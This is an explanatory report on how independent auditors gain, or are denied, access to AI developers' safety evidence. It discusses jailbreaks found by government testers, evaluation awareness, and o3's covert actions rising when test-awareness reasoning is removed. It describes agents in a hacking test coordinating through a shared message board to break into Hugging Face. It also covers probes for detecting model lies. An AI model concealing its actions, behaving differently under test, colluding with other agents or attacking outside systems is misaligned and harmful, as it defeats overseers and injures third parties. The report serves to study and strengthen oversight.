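# Auditor access to AI developers' safety evidence, and the developer's power to limit or suspend an audit

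## What is an independent audit of an AI developer, and who controls it?

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside party compares the company's claims about the safety of its systems with the evidence and reports a conclusion. The developers in question, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and keep much of what they know about them confidential. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as reasons that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An auditor can read evidence that the public cannot and report what follows from it.

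The public cannot check the auditor's evidence, so an audit can justify trust only in what the auditor was able to see. An inspector, an official who examines a company under legal powers, can demand to see more. Almost all outside work on AI developers up to late 2026 has instead depended on the developer's agreement.

The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed definition, using "frontier" to mean within about a year of the best existing systems. It divides an audit into two activities, verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. In an audit, the auditor then compares the result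 of the evaluation with a standard, such as a regulation, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. Both activities require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper uses "assessment" as a broader term that covers audits and the many assessments that fall short of one.

Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible, so by their scale no current audit can rule out such deception. The scale is a proposal, and several of its more than forty authors work at organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from wider demand for them. The low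 rating of current practice is perhaps more persuasive because of that interest.

Developers tend to define the work more narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. The definition does not cover how the company makes its decisions.

### Four kinds of work that share the name

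The oldest of these is model testing. An outside team receives a model, often before release, and measures what it can do or tries to get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did both with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets users circumvent the safeguards. Such a result applies to the version tested. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

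An outsider who reviews a developer's own risk report looks for flaws in the developer's argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done this several times for Anthropic. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique by an Anthropic team, and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. According to METR's published summary (2025), this exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The reviewers acknowledged that their practices at the time would not withstand a developer who set out to game the review.

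Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so an assessor who studies one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. If a company used a dangerous model internally and never released it, for example, testing its public products would not reveal the problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, is probably the closest to a whole-company assessment so far. It covered only one family of risks, those from AI agents that the companies use internally and that might act against their developers' intentions.

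An incident investigation tries to find out why something went wrong and whether it was an isolated failure. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, conducted one after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

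### Confirming the developer's work, or testing its claims by other means

Within any of these activities the outsider can follow the developer's methods or bring different ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, built its classification on this difference. In Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), *confirmation* means checking how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. It takes several forms:

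- In replication testing, the assessor runs the developer's tests again. If a developer reports that a model falls just below a danger threshold for autonomous AI research, an assessor might repeat those particular tests, and may turn up coding errors or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording.
- In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether the tests measure what the developer claims they measure. A hacking exercise might reveal real offensive ability, or merely skill at puzzles. This kind of review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test.
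- In a holistic review, the assessor traces the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

In *robustness* assessments, the assessor chooses how to examine the same safety claims. The methods include adversarial testing, in which the assessor attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. The Forum adds *supplementation*, in which outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra labor and do less to evaluate its claims.

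An auditor who only confirms the developer's results will tend to examine only the questions the developer chose. If the developer never tested for some failure, even a perfect replication of its tests will not expose the gap. Independent methods can expose it, but they take more time and usually require more access. The Forum recommends combining confirmation with independent methods for models near a danger threshold, and it leaves the timing and depth of the engagement to developers.

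### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

METR has said that its first assessments of AI models were not audits. In March 2023, when it was still a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It later corrected people who had taken these tests for official oversight, describing them as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a decision to release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI did not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) or see the final version released to the public.

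The team became METR, an independent nonprofit, in December 2023. During 2024 it tested more models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, in partnership with their developers. Government institutes became involved through voluntary agreements, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. In October 2025 METR moved from testing models to reviewing a developer's argument about one, when it published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report. A second such review followed in March 2026, for which METR (2026) again had an unredacted copy. That month METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The four-company pilot appeared in May, and the Hugging Face investigation in August.

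In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise, and later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside auditors. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team such access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as the company's first "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

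### The parties and what they want

Developers want outsiders to believe them, and Brundage and colleagues expect a good audit to reassure customers, investors and insurers. But developers also want to protect what they know. These aims conflict because a fact about training can be both valuable intellectual property and a reason for concern. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open during negotiations.

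Auditors want access and freedom to publish, and presumably also to be invited back. Financial ties to developers complicate these aims. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it model access and free usage. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out holding equity in the company or depending on it. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still have a commercial reason to please Anthropic.

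Employees know where the problems are, but they have the most to lose by describing them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, credits staff interviews with revealing an assessor's blind spots. But OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees have to consider them when deciding whether to talk to an auditor.

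A regulator wants findings it can act on. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full, unredacted audit report in some cases. The public bears much of the risk but takes no part when a developer and an auditor negotiate their contract. It needs the audit's conclusion and some account of what the auditor could not examine.

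### Claims, attestations and evidence

A claim is what the developer asserts. After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI claimed that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer reported that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may well have been right, but a reader outside the company had only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

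An attestation is a formal claim that the developer puts on record and that somebody must answer for. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An attestation makes a false statement riskier for the developer, but the developer is still the only source for the claim.

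Evidence that the auditor obtains itself, by running an experiment or drawing its own sample of records, depends less on the developer's honesty than evidence the developer supplies. Most material falls in between. An internal document that predates the audit is generally better evidence than an answer written for the auditor, but the developer may still have chosen which documents to hand over. METR's first assessment under the November agreement also falls in between. METR will set its own priorities and sample records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), but only within that run and on agreed terms of access.

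### Where the developer can shape the result

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR's list of its own assessments since 2023 labels all but three "Partnership". The three exceptions concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that their makers release for anyone to run. An audit of a closed model starts with the developer's consent, and the developer can then influence the audit at four points.

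A developer can control what the auditor sees. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four assessors can read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its critics seem to be right that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised.

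The developer also affects whether the work continues. Apollo has four months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend a longer follow-on but have not begun it. A second METR assessment is pending agreement on its scope. The Hugging Face investigators initially had two days on site and got six in total because OpenAI invited them back twice.

The developer may also decide which employees speak in interviews and who else is in the room. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI notes that assessors can ask to speak to others. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

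Finally, a developer may have some say over the auditor's draft. It has a fair interest in correcting factual errors and removing secrets, and Brundage and colleagues would guarantee it a structured chance to correct errors. This differs from editorial control, which is the power to change or block a conclusion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but evaluators on its lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

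## What evidence does an auditor need to see?

How much a developer can hide by limiting access depends on which claim the auditor is checking. Developers commonly claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability, that a safeguard works, or that management followed the company's safety policy. An auditor could have excellent evidence about one of these claims and almost none about the other two.

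### Three claims and the evidence for them

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. One successful attack in testing would disprove this, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the model may have refused or the tester may not have known how to draw out its full ability. The auditor therefore needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and enough time to test it thoroughly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can help a tester tell a refusal from a real inability. The auditor could also use logs of the developer's own tests to check how hard its staff tried, and speak to the people who ran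 those tests, who may remember results left out of the final report. Finally, the auditor needs a list of the developer's other models to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", the mistake of judging a company by its best-behaved product.

To check a safeguard, the auditor instead needs the product as customers receive it, with every protection running. Being able to switch the protections off one at a time also helps, because when the model itself refuses a request, the auditor may not be able to tell whether a filter would have blocked it. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details including the filters' scores and known weaknesses.

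Any such result, like AISI's for GPT-5.5, holds only for the configuration the auditor tested. So the auditor also needs deployment logs showing which version was running and when, and incident reports and user complaints showing what the safeguards missed. The engineers who handle alerts can explain what happens after a filter catches something. The auditor may also have to check how the developer stores the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards.

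Access to a model doesn't show whether management followed its policy. If the policy requires a safety test before release, the auditor needs the dated test results, release checklist and messages approving the release. Brundage and colleagues add escalation logs, which record the concerns that staff passed upward, and minutes of board meetings. They also propose that auditors interview staff in the safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how decisions are made in practice. This evidence helps an auditor judge all the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment is less reliable if its author had to finish it in time for an imminent launch, and an auditor can discover that only by finding out who wrote it and under what pressure.

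Brundage and colleagues list nearly forty kinds of source that a developer might make available to an auditor, sorted into six groups: access to the system, information about the system, records of governance and process, operational material such as internal messages and walkthroughs, feedback from outsiders, and public information. Only seven of the forty or so are forms of access to the system itself, yet much of the published debate about auditor access has been about those seven.

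### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Software testers classify tests by how much of a program's inner workings the tester can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied this classification to AI and added a category for documents and other context:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs.
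- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the internals. These might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer.
- With white-box access, the auditor can see everything inside the model, including its weights, and can fine-tune it. The developer can allow nearly all of this without letting the weights leave its servers.
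- With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees how the developer built and deployed the system, through material such as training data, code and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues explain that even an auditor with a complete copy of a model needs outside-the-box access to evaluate the developer's methods or data. This access therefore does not belong on the same scale as the other kinds.

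Researchers draw the boundaries between the other categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, and call it white-box only if the auditor can also choose the measure of error that the training tries to reduce. A developer and its critic could therefore use different names for the same arrangement and both be right. An audit report that lists what the auditor could do is more useful than one that only names the category of access.

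The case that Casper and colleagues make against black-box audits begins with the number of possible inputs. There are far too many to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A finite set of queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions it cannot show that none does. White-box access lets the auditor search more systematically, because it reveals which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this sort of search. Researchers worked out the attacks on an open model, whose internals they could see, and then found that the same attacks worked on the closed ones. (This also suggests that an auditor with only black-box access is not helpless, since such attacks can transfer.)

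White-box access may also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. By querying the model, the auditor can collect examples in which it does not appear to pander. With access to the internals, the auditor can look for any trace of the user having revealed a political leaning. Finding that there is none would be much better evidence than a set of innocuous answers, because the model would have no leaning to pander to. In practice, the auditor would find only that a particular method had detected no trace, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

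Fine-tuning is most directly relevant to claims about dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to suppress harmful abilities, and researchers have found that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this suppression. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can find out whether an ability is missing or only suppressed. The difference matters a great deal if customers will be able to fine-tune the model or if someone might steal it.

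Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, were more favourable to black-box audits. They argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. They left open when an auditor would need more, so they disagree less with Casper and colleagues than it might seem. But they also wrote that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which now looks doubtful.

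### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testing fails if a model behaves differently during a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's capacity to distinguish a test from real use and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that this capacity undermines black-box tests for deception in particular. A deceptive model that recognised a test could behave well until it ended.

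Some models say in their chain of thought that they suspect they are being tested. According to Apollo, the developers of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark all reported such remarks. Apollo and OpenAI examined whether the remarks matter by editing the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed the passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions, in which the model conceals what it is doing, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have found little more than half of the covert behaviour that appeared when the passages were removed. An auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it required changing the model's reasoning partway through.

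A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo cites work by Anthropic that looked for signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's activations. Researchers found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

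Apollo therefore makes three recommendations. Outside evaluators should receive at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should have the same kinds of access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it.

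Apollo carries out evaluations of this kind and would benefit from better access. Its view is also not independent of the Casper, Brundage and Charnock papers, since three of its staff co-wrote the first and Casper is an author of all three. But its request for equal access is still hard to dismiss, because it is based on what developers do. Anthropic evidently thought that it could not assess its own models properly by reading their outputs, so it would need a good reason to expect that an outsider could.

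Apollo goes further than its evidence when it says evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this always materially affects black-box results. The figures come from a few models, and the effect on o3 was large but did not make the tests worthless. There may also be other remedies, such as studying logs of real use, which contain no test for the model to recognise. But such logs show only what has already happened. "White-box" is also a somewhat misleading name for what Apollo wants, because fine-tuning and limited access to activations are grey-box on Charnock's scale. Only the ability to alter a model's internal state clearly goes beyond that.

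### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Apollo did not measure how much an auditor gains from each additional layer of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attempted this, and varied the auditor's data and computing power as well. (Cen is the co-author of the 2024 paper on black-box audits.)

Their framework has seven steps. The researcher first chooses a quantity for an auditor to estimate, ψ, and then a measure of how good the estimates are. The third step is to build a probe, h, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. The probe takes the information S that the auditor can get from the model and returns an estimate, h(S). Fourth, the researcher decides which resources to vary, in this case the level of access ℓ, the number of queries n, and the probe's number of parameters p, which stands in for computing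 power. The researcher then trains and scores a probe at every combination of ℓ, n and p, repeats this with different probe designs, and keeps the best score for each combination.

The final step is to draw curves through the combinations that give equally good results. If one curve passes through both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, the auditor could make up for shallower access with more queries and get equally good results. Goyal and colleagues call resources that can be traded in this way "fungible". If they are right that auditors can sometimes make this trade, a developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals might offer more queries instead.

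At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. At the next level, it also received numerical scores or probabilities behind the output. Higher levels gave it access to the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of the model's internal computation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, a measure of unfairness equal to the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. Each model has only one such gap, so the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, adjusting the training so that some had large gaps and others small ones.

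More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is roughly what one would expect, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and an auditor who can collect enough outputs has little reason to examine the model's internals.

In the second task, the auditor sends the model an input, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and made the fraud hard to spot by choosing substitute inputs that were close to the originals but produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored the probes by how well they separated manipulated responses from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

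A probe given only the output scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Access to the numerical score behind the output added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, presumably because it preserved details of the input that later layers had lost. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. Access was therefore essential here, but it did not make detection reliable, since the average gains add up to a score of only about 0.7.

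For the third task, the researchers used four existing language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The probe had to classify replies from Liars' Bench, a published dataset, as lies or not. In the part used for training, the model had to label a statement true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had no access to the instructions.

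Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts did not fully make up for lacking that first layer. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 of a probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

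The results behind these averages differed greatly between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and where extra data could replace hidden layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on one model might get it wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in one new setting, where a model under pressure from a user with harmful intent chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. Deeper access sometimes made the results worse, as did more data. The probes probably did worse because they had learned to recognise the particular circumstances of the lies they trained on, such as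 the presence of an instruction to deceive.

### How far the results apply to audits of companies

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers, the largest with 32 units. They are much simpler than the systems OpenAI or Anthropic would show an auditor. The language models are much closer to those systems, but the researchers used benchmark data and a single kind of question. They acknowledge both limits and say their curves do not represent all possible audits.

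The researchers also knew the right answers, which they needed to train the probes, whereas an auditor at a company is unlikely to receive 3,000 of the model's replies with the lies already marked. They measured computing power only by the size of the probe, but a real auditor mostly needs it to run long and expensive tests. The published contour plots show the best of 64 runs, which probably overstates the probes' performance. However, a cleverer auditor might do better than any of the probes with the same resources, and the researchers call their scores a lower bound.

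None of the tasks corresponds closely to the three claims at the start of this section. The second claim comes closest, because an auditor testing a safeguard needs to know that the developer is returning genuine responses from the right system. The experiments do not show how much an auditor gains from a release checklist or an interview. Goyal and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend the framework to documents and logs, but it is hard to see how they would measure degrees of candour as they measure hidden layers. The specific numbers are therefore of little use for company audits, but the finding that the most valuable resource depends on the question seems much more likely to hold.

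On a narrow reading, the diminishing returns support Apollo's argument for access to activations, because the first layer of activations made more difference than anything else in the lie-detection task. But they weaken the case for demanding every layer. If one layer gives an auditor nearly all of the benefit, a developer might reasonably offer that layer and withhold the rest.

But Goyal and colleagues did not study models that recognise tests, and their probes could only observe. In Apollo's most convincing experiments, researchers edited a model's reasoning or suppressed part of its internal state, and watched its behaviour change. Measuring how much a probe can read from successive layers does not show what an auditor would gain from being able to intervene. Goyal and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether greater access helps. In one exercise, a team with access to a model's weights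 and training data uncovered a hidden objective, and a team restricted to black-box access did not. In another, white-box probes detected deception only slightly better than black-box methods.

The probes' failure on new kinds of lies is a more serious problem for Apollo's argument. Apollo says that training is less likely to suppress signs of deception in a model's activations than in its visible outputs. This may be true, but the auditor still has to interpret the activations. A probe trained on lies that researchers told the model to produce may not detect the lies that matter, and an auditor who trusted it could become more confident without being better informed. It seems that an auditor who wants to rule out deception by a model that can tell it is being tested will need access to the model's internals, and that even with this access nobody can yet do so reliably. The same access would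 add little to an audit of claims about average outputs and nothing to an audit of claims about management.

### Levels of access and the EU Code of Practice

Auditors and developers need a way to agree on terms before an audit begins. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to use both.

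Access Level 1 gives the evaluator black-box access, including the chain of thought, helpful-only versions of the model and the ability to turn filters off. The evaluator learns which safeguards exist and how they perform, but receives only the developer's assertions about its internal test results. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind the model's outputs, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. Level 3 adds full access to activations, the complete internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. The evaluator has at least 20 business days at Levels 1 and 2, and more than 20 at Level 3. The paper suggests Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

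Charnock and colleagues designed these levels to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. It describes three standards that might count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match Level 1 to "best practice" (despite its name, the least demanding of the three), Level 2 to "the state of the art" and Level 3 to "more innovative" methods.

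Charnock and colleagues treat Level 1 as the minimum under the Code, though they warn that best practice is not necessarily enough to comply. The opening principles of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* suggest a higher starting point. They state that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If this applies to evaluators' access, Level 2 would be normal for a risky model, and a developer would have to justify giving only Level 1. Apollo would have regulators raise the standard further by defining the state of the art to include activations. It points out that the Code already lists activations among the things in-house evaluators may need.

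Practice has sometimes fallen short even of Level 1. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, the researchers could find no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. They relied on public information and wrote before the embedded assessments of autumn 2026, so their account may be out of date.

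Charnock and colleagues also maintain that the different aspects of access are not substitutes for one another, which appears to contradict Goyal and colleagues. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may be very hard to find from outside even for an evaluator who has read all the training data. Yet Charnock and colleagues also accept that better model access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because an evaluator who sees probabilities needs fewer samples. The experiments suggest that both papers are partly right. Queries could replace access for answering questions about average outputs, but no number of queries could replace it for checking whether the developer had swapped the responses.

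### Levels of assurance

The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues cover the whole company, not only its models.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What may still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through black-box access; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Capabilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
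| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff across several teams | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

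Brundage and colleagues recommend level-one audits as a minimum for frontier AI and level-two audits as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level-one audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level-two audit $1 million or more. The upper levels might cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest developers, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle.

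Real investigations do not always fit the scale. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that examined the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved, although even a level-one auditor should be able to. The team also had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

The step from level one to level two matters most for claims about management. At level two, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and check its records to see whether staff followed the release process, rather than trust the company's account of its procedures. That could support a finding that management followed its policy for a particular release. But the auditor would still assume that the sampled records were representative and that the company was not trying to deceive.

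## How can an auditor tell whether the evidence is complete?

An auditor can check a sample of a developer's records for accuracy, but checking them more carefully will not show whether the developer handed over all the relevant records. Suppose a developer has reports on 200 safety incidents and gives the auditor only the 40 that its staff resolved within a day. All 40 reports may be true, but an auditor who concluded from them that the company usually resolves incidents within a day would be wrong, because it did so in only one in five cases.

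Evidence can be incomplete even when the developer does not intend to deceive anyone. Somebody has to decide which of several million files to retrieve, usually by searching for particular words or dates, and their choice of words reflects what they already believe about the event. Staff who think they are dealing with a break-in will search for signs of one, so the auditor receives good evidence about the break-in and perhaps very little about what led up to it. The auditor therefore needs to know how the developer selected the records, and to check them against evidence that did not go through the same selection.

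The most detailed public account of such a check is probably METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work on OpenAI's premises.

### What the investigators agreed to examine

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' main evidence was therefore the messages on the board and the transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and written reasoning.

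On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them only for testing or also in its internal work?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate to any significant extent, and how?
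7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators also could not assess whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face.

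OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, a claim the investigators had no remit to check. The end date has better support. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July, Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts were consistent with this. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later, which is presumably why The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* described the scope as a single week.

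Relevant events took place both before and after the agreed window. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had trained during that period. On 19 July, after the window ended, agents compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Someone who read only the July transcripts might have thought that the agents invented the message board on 8 July. The investigators avoided this mistake because OpenAI had discussed the earlier boards publicly and its researchers also mentioned them. But they could not investigate what the agents had learned from those boards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

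OpenAI did not let the investigators run the main model, saying that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for records themselves, but they could ask for datasets, and OpenAI supplied several. They spoke with nine researchers and eventually had a nearly complete set of transcripts for one week. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation like this needs the ability to run every model involved and to scan training data for similar incidents, as well as transcripts and interviews.

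### From 80 transcripts to about 1,300

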